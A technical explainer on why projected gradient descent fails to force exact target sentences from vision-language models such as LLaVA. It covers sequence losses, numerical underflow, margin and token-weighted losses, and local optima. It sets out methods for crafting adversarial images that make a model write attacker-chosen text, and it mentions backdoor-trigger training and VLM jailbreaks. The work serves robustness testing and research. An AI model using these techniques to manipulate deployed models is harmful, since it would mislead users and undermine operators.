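# Why projected gradient descent fails on vision-language models

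## What is an image attack on a vision-language model, and how does projected gradient descent carry it out?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and writes text in reply. For example, given a photograph and the request "Please describe the image", it writes a caption. As with earlier image classifiers, altering the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can completely change a VLM's output. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the search for it an attack. Many of them run such attacks to measure how robust a model is. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every pixel a little in whichever direction helps the attack, then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value.

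PGD has been the standard test for image classifiers since about 2017. But Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025) that it failed when they tried to make a VLM write one particular sentence.

### From pixels to words

The VLM was LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built by connecting the existing image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to Vicuna, an existing language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. Each vector starts out describing one patch, and the encoder's attention layers then mix in information from the rest of the picture (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*).

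The language model cannot use those vectors directly. It works with tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector called an embedding. LLaVA therefore uses a connector to convert each patch vector into a visual token, a vector of the same size as a word embedding. In the first version, the connector is a single matrix. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses a two-layer network and takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). An image of that size becomes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 visual tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). LLaVA puts these in one sequence with the prompt's tokens, and the language model processes both kinds in the same way.

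A visual token can sit anywhere in the embedding space, even where no word does, and it shifts smoothly as the pixels change. That is a large part of why the image is more convenient to attack than the text prompt, which an attacker can change only by swapping one token for another.

The language model uses the combined sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end-of-sequence token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. The alternative is to draw at random according to the probabilities, which gives different captions on different runs and makes a test harder to repeat.

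The model computes token probabilities from the pixels with ordinary neural-network arithmetic, so backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing gradients) can run back to the image. It gives one number per pixel, which measures how fast a given probability would rise or fall if that pixel got slightly brighter. But picking a token provides no useful gradient, because the choice switches abruptly from one token to another.

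### The attack as a constrained problem

Suppose the photograph shows a harbour and the attacker wants the caption "A dog asleep on a red sofa". Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one, $p$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the target sequence, the exact tokens that the attacker wants. The problem is then

$$\max_{x'} \; P(y \mid x', p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x', p)$$

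subject to $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ and $0 \le x'_i \le 1$ for every pixel $i$.

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Budgets are usually multiples of 1/255 because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A budget of 4/255 therefore lets a pixel move by up to four brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. ("Pixel" here means one of a colour pixel's red, green and blue values, so the limit applies to each.) Wang and colleagues use budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. *PDA* (2026), a VLM defence paper, tests budgets from 2/255 to 8/255.

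This is a *targeted* attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares it with an *untargeted* attack, in which the attacker only pushes the model away from the correct caption. Both attacks have the same budget, but the untargeted attacker has far more ways to succeed because almost any wrong caption will do.

Each factor in the product above takes the earlier *target* tokens as given, whatever the model itself would have written. This is called *teacher forcing*. To score "asleep", the attacker feeds in "A dog", even if the model would have begun "Several boats". One pass through the model then scores all the target tokens at once, without picking any tokens along the way, so the gradient can be computed back to the pixels. Liu and colleagues train LLaVA on a product of the same form, so an attacker can use the training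 loss unchanged and adjust the pixels instead of the weights.

During testing, the model continues from its own output rather than from the target words. If the target token is the most probable one at every position under teacher forcing, greedy decoding reproduces the target, because each correct token gives the next position the same context it had under teacher forcing. But if "cat" is more probable than "dog" at the second position, the model writes "A cat", and a high score for "asleep" after "A dog" then guarantees nothing about what comes next.

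Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack with that access is a *white-box* attack. A real attacker may not have the weights, but someone testing robustness usually does and wants to know the worst case. The prompt normally stays fixed and harmless while only the image changes, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which tests LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision.

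The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the stated success criterion. That criterion is worth checking each time. Wang and colleagues remark that string matching suits the task of forcing a chosen sentence, yet their ASR formula relies on GPT-4o's judgment, and for this task they ask GPT-4o whether the target output has "manipulated" the response. A caption with one wrong word would fail string matching but might well pass GPT-4o's check.

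### One step of PGD

It is convenient to minimise a loss instead of maximising a probability. The *sequence loss* $L$ is the negative logarithm of the product above, so it falls exactly when the probability of the target rises. PGD starts at or near the original image and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big).$$

At each step, the attacker runs the model on the current image $x_k$ and backpropagates to get the gradient, which has one number per pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same fixed amount $\alpha$, the step size, against the sign of its number. The projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left its allowed interval to the nearest allowed value. For pixel $i$, the interval runs from $\max(x_i - \varepsilon, 0)$ to $\min(x_i + \varepsilon, 1)$. It is always measured from the original image, so the changes cannot add up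 past the budget however many steps the attacker takes. Wang and colleagues write the update with a plus sign and the gradient of the probability itself. This gives the same update because taking a logarithm multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which doesn't change its signs.

Throwing away the size of the gradient looks wasteful. For a per-pixel limit it is in fact the best choice, at least over short distances. For a small move $v$ the loss changes by roughly

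$$L(x + v) - L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i v_i,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. If the only restriction is that no $v_i$ may exceed $\alpha$ in size, the pixels do not compete with each other, and the sum splits into separate problems, one for each pixel. A pixel with positive $g_i$ should go down by the full $\alpha$, and a pixel with negative $g_i$ should go up by the full $\alpha$, no matter how small $g_i$ is. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) gives this argument and adds the one exception: where $g_i$ is exactly zero, any allowed value is equally good. The predicted fall in the loss is $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, which *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives as a general result about steepest descent under a limit on the largest coordinate. Under a limit on the ordinary straight-line length of the move, pixels would have to share a common allowance,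 and the best direction would be the gradient itself.

The sum also explains why invisible changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that if the average gradient entry has size $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the total effect is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no single pixel changes by more. A 336 × 336 colour image has 338,688 values, so at $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 the predicted effect is more than 5,000 times the average entry. This prediction relies on the straight-line approximation, which becomes less accurate as the move gets longer, so projected gradient descent takes many small steps.

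### Two steps on a two-pixel image

Take an image with two pixels at brightness levels 100 and 200 out of 255, a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 3/255. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, counted in levels, and suppose that the loss happens to be

$$L = 6 - a + \tfrac{1}{8}(b + 2)^2.$$

At the start $a = b = 0$, the loss is 6.5 and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). The first pixel should go up and the second down, so PGD moves them to 103 and 197. By the approximation, the loss should fall by 3 × (1 + 0.5) = 4.5. (For a step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its larger entry is 3, the predicted fall would be only 3.75.) The loss actually falls by 3.375, because it curves in $b$.

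At the new point the gradient is (−1, −0.25), so both pixels should now go up, and the step takes them to 106 and 200. The first is six levels above its original value, two more than the budget allows, so the projection sets it to 104. The second is back at its original value, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 200 | 6.5 |
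| After step 1 | 103 | 197 | 3.125 |
| Step 2, before projection | 106 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Step 2, after projection | 104 | 200 | 2.5 |

The loss has gone down at each completed step, but it is still above the best allowed value of 2, which occurs with the pixels at 104 and 198. More steps of this size will not get there, because the first pixel stays at its limit while the second keeps alternating between 197 and 200. With a step of 1/255, the second pixel would move from 200 to 198 and stop. PGD can therefore miss the optimum because of a poor choice of step size, even when the loss has only one minimum.

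### How PGD became the default test

Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient and called it the fast gradient sign method. Others then repeated the step, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the repeated version a standard. Mądry and colleagues wanted to defend classifiers by training them on the worst image within the budget, so they needed a search that came close to finding it.

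A single step is a poor test of a model's robustness. For example, one of their classifiers, trained in this way on the small photographs of CIFAR10, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD. The one-step test therefore overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

To test whether a better search would have brought the figure down further, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each of their two datasets. The runs ended at many widely separated points with nearly the same loss. PGD can end in a local optimum, a point that no small allowed change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, but here it hardly seemed to matter which one it found. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, while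 granting that isolated better points might exist. Their evidence is empirical and comes from classifiers that choose among ten labels.

Still, it gave testers a reason to trust PGD, which was already simple to run. Using only the sign of the gradient helps keep it simple, because each step then has a fixed size, which makes $\alpha$ easier to choose. *TTP* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP-style models, calls PGD the "*de facto* standard benchmark" for robustness, and *PDA* uses it as the first white-box test of its defence.

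Malik and colleagues report success rates near 100% in making the standard LLaVA model produce captions chosen by the attacker. They ran 10,000 iterations of Auto-PGD, a variant of projected gradient descent that carries over part of the previous move and shortens its steps when progress stalls.

By contrast, when Wang and colleagues ran plain PGD on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and images, starting from the unaltered image, they got no image that produced the chosen output. They explain that the probability of a sentence comes from a long chain of conditional predictions, whereas an attack on a classifier has only one distribution to shift. They argue that approximation errors at each step then leave PGD "highly susceptible to local optima and gradient discontinuities caused by its projection operator".

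## Why is a whole sentence harder to optimise for than a class label?

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to make one label more probable than the others. Getting a model to output the caption "A dog asleep on a red sofa" is harder because the same set of pixel changes has to make the right token the most probable one at every position. Wang and colleagues argue that this is part of the reason PGD fails.

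The contrast between optimising for a label and for a sentence predates VLMs. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied Show-and-Tell, a captioning system in which a recurrent network writes a caption word by word from an image classifier's features. They first attacked the classifier alone with two standard methods, and both produced the chosen label every time. When the full system captioned the altered images, the caption named the chosen object, or a broader category containing it, in only 34.5% of cases for one method and 22.4% for the other. Neither attack had tried to change the caption, so these low rates reflect what the attacks optimised for more than how hard it is to change a caption. When Chen and colleagues optimised for the caption itself, they got the exact target sentence for 95.8% of images.

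They also argue that each caption is like a separate label, so the attacker must single out one from an almost infinite number. That overstates the problem, because with teacher forcing the attacker never searches through whole sentences. A 20-token target becomes 20 classification problems, each with a known answer. Any extra difficulty must come from solving them all with the same pixels, or from the difference between the loss and what the model does when it generates text freely.

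### The gradient of a sentence

Write $q_t$ for the probability of the $t$-th target token, given the image, the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The probability of the whole target is then $P = \prod_t q_t$. By the product rule,

$$\nabla P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{s \ne t} q_s\Big) \nabla q_t .$$

The product in brackets is $P$ with one factor missing, which is $P / q_t$. Since $\nabla q_t / q_t$ is the gradient of $\log q_t$,

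$$\nabla P = P \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\nabla q_t}{q_t} = P \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log q_t = P \, \nabla \log P .$$

Suppose a target has two tokens with probabilities $q_1 = 0.5$ and $q_2 = 0.1$, and brightening a certain pixel by one level raises $q_1$ by 0.02 and lowers $q_2$ by 0.01. PGD should darken this pixel, even though brightening it adds more to $q_1$ than it takes from $q_2$. The logarithm of the target's probability, $P = q_1 q_2$, changes by the sum of the relative changes in $q_1$ and $q_2$. Brightening raises $q_1$ by 4% of its value but lowers $q_2$ by 10%, so $\log P$ changes at a rate of 0.02/0.5 − 0.01/0.1 = −0.06 per level.

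Darkening the pixel lowers $q_1$, so a step that makes the whole sentence more likely can make one of its tokens less likely. With 20 tokens, each pixel moves according to the sign of a sum of 20 terms, one per token, and some of those terms will usually have the opposite sign to the sum. An attack on a classifier has only one such term.

However, the formula doesn't make the loss any rougher than a classifier's. The model computes its *output* iteratively, but it computes the teacher-forced loss in one pass, and each $\log q_t$ is as smooth a function of the pixels as the log-probability of a class label. The approximation errors that Wang and colleagues mention also occur with classifiers, because a step of finite length follows a straight line while the loss curves.

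### When the probability rounds to zero

In exact arithmetic, PGD takes the same steps whether it follows $P$ or $\log P$, but computers round. Suppose that a target has 25 tokens and that each starts with a probability of 0.01. The product of these probabilities is $10^{-50}$, which the computer stores as zero because the smallest positive number in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The derivative of $P$ with respect to any one $q_t$ is the product of the other 24 probabilities, $10^{-48}$, which also rounds to zero. Every sign in the gradient is then zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged however many steps it takes. In 16-bit half precision, four such tokens are enough.

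The logarithm of the same product is about −115, which any format can hold, and its gradient is healthy. To see how healthy, look at the logits, the raw scores $z_k$ that the model turns into probabilities by the softmax formula $q_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For target token $y_t$,

$$-\log q_t = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{y_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log q_t)}{\partial z_{y_t}} = q_t - 1 .$$

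At $q_t = 0.01$ the derivative is −0.99, close to its maximum magnitude of 1. The logarithm therefore gives the largest gradients to the target tokens with the lowest probability. The derivative of $P$ with respect to the same logit is $P(1 - q_t)$, about $10^{-50}$, so an attacker who uses the raw probability starts on a plateau, where the objective barely changes.

Wang and colleagues use the raw probability in their objective, their PGD update and the algorithm for their own attack. If their PGD code followed the equations literally, a zero gradient could explain its failure without any local optima. There are two reasons to doubt that it did. In one experiment, they used random token sequences as targets for their own attack. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the product of the probabilities of about ten random tokens is near the smallest number single precision can represent,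 yet the attack disrupted the model's descriptions of at least 78% of images at a budget of 4/255. Their algorithm also subtracts each step, which would lower the target's probability if the objective were the raw probability, but is correct for minimising a negative logarithm. So the code for their own attack probably uses the logarithm, but the equations alone don't show whether the failed PGD run did too.

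*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as a sum of negative log-probabilities and calls losses of this form a core component of recent attacks on language models and VLMs.

### Why a low average loss is not enough

Attack code often reports the sequence loss as an average per token. Suppose two altered images each have a 20-token target. With the first image, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 19 of the target tokens and 0.05 to the remaining one. With the second, it assigns 0.6 to all 20.

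| | Nineteen tokens at 0.99, one at 0.05 | Twenty tokens at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chance of the full target under random sampling | 4.1% | 0.0037% |
| Greedy decoding | Almost certainly fails | Always succeeds |

A token with probability 0.6 is always the most likely one, because all the others share only 0.4. A token with probability 0.05 is the most likely only if no other token exceeds 0.05, so the remaining 0.95 must be spread over at least 19 tokens. That can happen, but it is unusual in the middle of a caption.

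The loss correctly measures how likely the model is to write the target when it draws tokens at random, and by that measure the uneven image is more than a thousand times better. But a more likely target isn't necessarily the sentence that greedy decoding picks, so the loss doesn't measure success under greedy decoding. The teacher-forced product is the likelihood of the entire target, by the chain rule of probability, though papers often describe teacher forcing as an approximation. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for instance, present it as an efficient alternative to maximising that likelihood, which they consider too computationally demanding.

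A low enough loss does guarantee success. If the *summed* loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the product of the target tokens' probabilities is above one half. Each probability must then be above one half too, so every target token is the most likely one at its position. For 20 tokens, this requires an average loss below about 0.035. Above that level, the attacker has to let the model generate text to find out whether the attack worked. This check is worth repeating during the attack, because Wang, Liu and colleagues observe that with a fixed step size the loss fluctuates late in the run and the attack keeps switching between success and failure. The final image may therefore fail although an earlier one worked.

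In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a case where the average loss hid a failed token. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, on 200 photographs. The target was "A coconut.", which has three tokens including the full stop. They used PGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and a budget of 16/255, for 500 steps without a text prompt and another 500 with the captioning prompt. The teacher-forced loss reportedly came close to zero, but the model still described the original photograph when it generated text freely. They attribute this to the second token, "coconut", which ranked 3,488th in the vocabulary after "A" for every image. The attack could lower the average loss only by improving the other tokens.

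That explanation is plausible, but the figures are inconsistent. If 3,487 tokens rank ahead of "coconut", its probability is at most 1/3,488 and its loss is at least 8.2. Averaged over three tokens, the loss is at least 2.7, well above zero. The low loss and the poor rank must therefore come from different contexts. The rank is also identical for all 200 photographs, attacked or not. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this an "architectural constant", but it looks more like the result of a measurement that left out the image.

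Their count of outcomes is more useful. The loss fell below 0.5 for 47 images in the stage without a prompt. In free generation, the model's captions contained the target keyword for 38 of these images but not for the other nine. The change of prompt may have contributed to those nine failures, so they do not isolate the effect of teacher forcing.

### After the first wrong token

If the model writes "A cat" instead of "A dog", some of the attack's effect on "asleep" may carry over, because the two contexts are similar. If it begins with "Several boats", there is little reason to expect "asleep" next. The model will still finish a sensible sentence about boats, but the attacker has not prepared a way to influence what it writes in that context.

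A related problem occurs in training language models. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes that a model trained with teacher forcing may fail when it has to continue from text unlike its training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how such errors can cascade, and also a subtler effect that it credits to Bachmann and Nagarajan. When earlier target tokens reveal the later ones, the model can predict the later ones by copying, and the difficult early decision gets too little gradient.

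Something similar happens in attacks. One of the sentences that Wang and colleagues forced with their own attack was "The Thirty-Ninth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems." After "Conference on Neural Information", a language model can predict "Processing Systems" with hardly any help from the image, so those tokens have a low loss before the attack changes any pixels, and they lower the average. The hardest tokens to force are at the beginning, where the model has to start naming a conference instead of describing the photograph. The parallel with training holds only partly, because under the log-probability loss, the logit of an improbable early token still gets a gradient of nearly 1 in magnitude. The easy tokens therefore make the average loss misleadingly low, but do less to weaken the gradient on the hard ones.

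One way to narrow the gap is to compute the loss using the context the model actually produces. Chen and colleagues did this in a variant of their attack that aimed only to make certain keywords appear anywhere in the caption. They had no fixed sentence to supply as context, so they started with the system's caption for the unaltered image and replaced it every five steps with the caption for the current altered image. For each keyword, the loss used the position where that keyword was closest to being the highest-scoring word. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the system captioned an altered picture of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

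"Dog" and "cat" might both come close to being the most likely word in the second position, which gives a low loss although only one of them can appear there. Chen and colleagues corrected this by excluding the other keywords from a position once one keyword ranked first there. They succeeded for 97.1% of images with one keyword and 96.0% with three. Including keywords is an easier goal than producing an exact sentence because the remaining words are unconstrained. For language models, researchers have also proposed losses computed on the model's own samples.

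### Longer targets

Wang and colleagues list target length as a limitation of their attack, because longer targets are harder to force. Some decline is expected. If each token independently had a 99% chance of matching the target, a 20-token target would succeed 82% of the time and a 100-token target 37%. This is too pessimistic for fluent text, where many later tokens follow almost automatically from earlier ones, but random tokens are not predictable in this way. The attacker also has to include the end-of-sequence token in the target, because a model that keeps writing past the target, as in "A dog asleep on a red sofa in a harbour", has failed to reproduce it exactly.

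Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, would transcribe a phrase of their choice. Each extra character in the chosen phrase required about 0.1 decibels more distortion, or roughly 1.2% in amplitude, so 50 extra characters would need a perturbation about 1.8 times as large. They also found longer original phrases easier to attack, which roughly cancelled the effect, although they could not establish this with statistical confidence. Image attacks have no equivalent offset, because the number of pixels does not grow with the length of the target.

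According to Arokiaraj and colleagues, Bailey and others found that in the VLM LLaVA-13B, the gap between the teacher-forced loss and free generation widened as the target got longer.

Wang and colleagues illustrate two target sentences, each nine words long. Their own attack made LLaVA produce both, so a target of that length is achievable, though its length may still make the search harder for PGD.

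### Losses that ignore tokens already won

The loss itself can be changed to suit greedy decoding better. (A more drastic change is to drop the text loss and make the visual tokens resemble those of another picture, as *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) does.) Chen and colleagues reasoned that the target token's logit doesn't have to be as large as possible. It only has to be larger than every other logit at that position. They therefore minimised

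$$\sum_{t} \max\Big(-\kappa,\ \max_{k \ne y_t} z_{t,k} - z_{t,y_t}\Big),$$

where $z_{t,k}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$ and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. Take $\kappa = 1$. If the target word has a logit of 4 and its strongest rival has 5, the term equals 1, and its gradient pushes the target up and the rival down. If the target has 7 and the rival 5, the difference is −2, the term stays at −1 and its gradient is zero. The search then spends its effort on positions where the target is still losing or is only narrowly ahead.

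How much this helps depends on how the probabilities are distributed. In the uneven example from the table, the log-probability loss already concentrates on the right token: it pushes the failed token's logit with a strength of 0.95 and the 19 others with 0.01 each, or 0.19 in total. Now suppose that 19 tokens have a probability of 0.6 and the last has 0.3, behind a rival at 0.5. The 19 tokens have already won, yet the log-probability loss pushes each of them with a strength of 0.4, or 7.6 in total, against 0.7 for the one that matters. With a margin of $\kappa = 0$, those 19 terms vanish. (These are pushes on logits, and the network determines how strongly each one reaches the pixels.)

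Chen and colleagues tested the margin loss on 1,000 photographs. Their targets were captions the system had written for other photographs, so it was able to write all of them. They ran the Adam optimiser for 1,000 steps. The 95.8% counts only exact matches, and the failed captions still shared many words with their targets. They report similar results for the log-probability loss, so the choice of loss made little difference in this test.

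Their figure is also a poor guide to what to expect at a budget such as 4/255. They penalised the total squared change, with no limit on the change to any one pixel, and weakened the penalty's relative weight, up to a limit, until the attack succeeded. An attack with a strict budget can't allow larger changes in this way, so it might benefit more from a loss that stops optimising tokens the model already predicts as the attacker wants.

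### Giving difficult tokens more weight

Carlini and Wagner illustrate the same wasted effort with a small example. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the network currently transcribes "ABCX". The standard training loss still rewards making the "A" more like an "A", although only the "X" has to change to a "D". They replaced this loss with a margin loss and gave each character its own weight. A single weight for the whole phrase would have to be large enough for the most difficult character, which would make it larger than necessary for all the others.

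The experiment covered 100 recordings with ten target phrases each. The standard loss succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of −31 decibels relative to the original sound. Starting from those solutions, the new loss reduced the mean to −38 decibels, less than half the previous amplitude. Carlini and Wagner changed the margin and the weights together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The recordings with quieter distortion were guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding. With beam search, which keeps several candidate transcriptions in play, the output was often close to the target but didn't match it, because the perturbation made the target only barely the top choice at each position and a different decoding method could select something else.

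Two papers from 2025 apply token weights to VLMs for other purposes. *TokenSwap* (2025) trains a hidden trigger into a model's weights. Its loss gives more weight to altered words to which the model still assigns low probability, and the model learns them faster than with the ordinary loss. The idea comes from focal loss, which multiplies each term by a power of $1 - q_t$. With a power of 2, a token with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0001, one with 0.6 gets 0.16 and one with 0.05 gets about 0.9.

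*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) is closer to an image attack because it optimises an image through a VLM, though the goal is to reconstruct training images. It weights each output token by how strongly the model attends to the image when predicting that token, and updates the weights as the image changes. In the conference example, the weights would probably be higher for the opening words than for "Processing Systems".

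Weights for a VLM attack would also have to account for token order. DeepSpeech computes its characters from the audio, so a wrong character doesn't affect the next one, but in a VLM the first wrong token changes the context for every token after it. An improvement to the fifteenth token can't show up in the output as intended while the second is still wrong, which is a reason to put the most weight on the first position where another token is more likely than the target.

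## Does the search get stuck in local optima?

One of Wang and colleagues' two explanations for PGD's failure on LLaVA is that it gets stuck in local optima. However, the loss can also stop falling because the search is on a plateau, the step is too large, or no image within the budget produces the target. The first three problems need different remedies, but the last has none because the model really does resist that attack.

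### Four ways for the loss to stall

All four can happen with a single pixel. Let $u$ be the change in the pixel's brightness, measured in levels. The budget is 4/255, so $u$ can range from −4 to 4. The search starts at $u = 0$, and the model outputs the target once the loss is below 1.5.

| Cause | Loss | Step size (levels) | Where PGD ends up | Loss there | Lowest allowed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
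| Local optimum | $6 + (3u^4 + 16u^3 - 6u^2 - 48u)/32$ | 1 | $u = 1$ | 4.9 | 1, at $u = -4$ |
| Plateau | $6 - 5/(1 + e^{-40(u-3)})$ | 1 | $u = 0$ | 6 | 1, at $u = 4$ |
| Oscillation | $1 + (u - 1.5)^2$ | 3 | Alternates between 0 and 3 | 3.25 | 1, at $u = 1.5$ |
| No solution within the budget | $6 - u$ | 1 | $u = 4$ | 2 | 2, at $u = 4$ |

In the local-optimum example, PGD takes one step up, reaches a point with zero gradient and stops. A much better point lies at the other end of the interval, but the loss rises to 6.9 on the way there, and small steps against the gradient never cross that hump.

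On the plateau, the gradient at the start is about $10^{-50}$, which rounds to zero, so the pixel doesn't move. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient that didn't round to zero would not have stopped it. If the 40 in the formula were a 4, the gradient at the start would be about −0.0001. The loss would hardly change for the first two steps, but PGD would reach $u = 4$ in four steps, with a loss of 1.1. So a plateau stops PGD only if the gradient is exactly zero, or so small that rounding errors determine its sign.

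The gradient stays large in the other two examples. When the search oscillates, the minimum lies halfway between the two points it visits, and a step of 1.5 levels would have reached it immediately. When there is no solution, each step moves the pixel outside its interval and the projection returns it to the limit. The limit is already the best allowed point, so only a larger budget would help.

A real image can be a local optimum only if every pixel inside its interval has a gradient of zero and every pixel at a limit has a gradient that pushes it further out. Some pixels may have settled while others oscillate, so a real stall can have several causes at once.

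### Restarts on image classifiers

The best-known evidence about local optima comes from image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts and found that the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. On the straight line between two endpoints, the loss got worse for the attacker towards the middle. The classifiers therefore had many local optima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them.

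This might not carry over to a sequence loss, for several reasons. Mądry and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, so any of nine wrong labels would do. Their images had at most 3,072 pixel values, less than a hundredth of the number in a LLaVA-1.5 input. A mediocre optimum is also more likely to fail when the target is a sentence. Suppose one run ends with a summed loss of 0.6 and another with 1.6. The loss of 0.6 is below ln 2, so greedy decoding will produce the target. The loss of 1.6 could come almost entirely from one token with a probability of 0.2, which will probably lose to another token. Two optima with similar losses can therefore give different results.

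It also did not hold for every classifier. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested several of other researchers' defences, including logit squeezing, which trains a network to keep its logits small. They compared it with adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains the network on attacked images. The table gives the share of 1,000 handwritten MNIST digits that each network still labelled correctly under PGD with a budget of 76.5/255.

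| Defence | 40 steps of 2.55/255, one start | 200 steps of 50/255, one start | 200 steps of 50/255, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, about half of the drop came from taking more and larger steps, and the other half came from restarts. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses from all 10,000 starts for a closely related defence, and for some images PGD succeeded only from a good starting point. So the search did get stuck in local optima here, and a tester using the default settings would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

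The undefended network, however, needed no restarts. The same was true when Mosbach and colleagues ran targeted attacks on small photographs from the Tiny ImageNet dataset. After 400 steps, an undefended network labelled 0.4% of the images correctly, whether the attack used one start or 100. The bad local optima seem to have come mainly from how the defended networks were trained. LLaVA has no such defence, so these results give little reason to expect bad local optima there, unless the sequence loss creates them.

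### Loss surfaces of VLMs

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) plots a token-level loss on a 200 × 200 grid and reports large flat regions and many local minima.

To make a plot like this, researchers take an image $x^*$, choose two patterns of pixel changes $d_1$ and $d_2$, and compute $L(x^* + a d_1 + b d_2)$ for many values of $a$ and $b$. The result is a two-dimensional slice through a function of hundreds of thousands of variables.

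A minimum in the slice need not be a local optimum of the full loss. For example, if $L = a^2 + b^2 - c$ and the plot covers only $a$ and $b$, it shows a bowl with its lowest point at $a = b = 0$. PGD would not stop there, because increasing $c$ still lowers the loss. For an image with 338,688 pixel values, the plot leaves out 338,686 directions, and PGD can move past the apparent minimum if the loss decreases along any one of them.

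A plot can also look flat around a point from which PGD would make rapid progress, particularly if the two patterns are random. Suppose all $n$ gradient entries have the same magnitude $m$. Moving every pixel by $\delta$ against the sign of its gradient lowers the loss by about $n \delta m$. If the signs of the moves are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $\sqrt{n}\, \delta m$, which is 582 times smaller for this image size.

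Mosbach and colleagues also started with two-dimensional plots, which showed many local optima for the defended classifiers. Their case is convincing because they then used restarts to confirm that the search gets stuck on these networks.

### Does the starting point matter for VLMs?

Some experiments on VLMs and related models vary the starting point. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares CLIP-style models that have different attention mechanisms. Running PGD from three random points per image raised the attack success rate but left the comparison between the models unchanged. The increase suggests that some images withstood one run but not another, though it doesn't explain why those runs failed. CLIP also doesn't generate text, so the attacker doesn't have to make the model produce a whole series of correct tokens.

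*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network, SPARK, to propose a starting perturbation for existing attacks. These attacks alter a photograph until several image encoders represent it much like a second photograph. An attack succeeds if other VLMs, whose weights it never used, give the altered photograph captions that fit the second one. After 600 steps, the strongest attack succeeded on 70.2% of the images when it started from SPARK's perturbations and 66.8% when it started from random ones.

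This gap should close if every start eventually leads to an equally good optimum, but the attack was still improving after 600 steps, so the runs from random points may have been unfinished. Success on other VLMs is also an unreliable measure of how well the search minimised its loss. Shahgir and colleagues' larger version of SPARK reached a lower loss than the original, but its images fooled the other VLMs less often. Their results show that a good start helps in a related problem, but they can't establish that the sequence loss has bad local optima.

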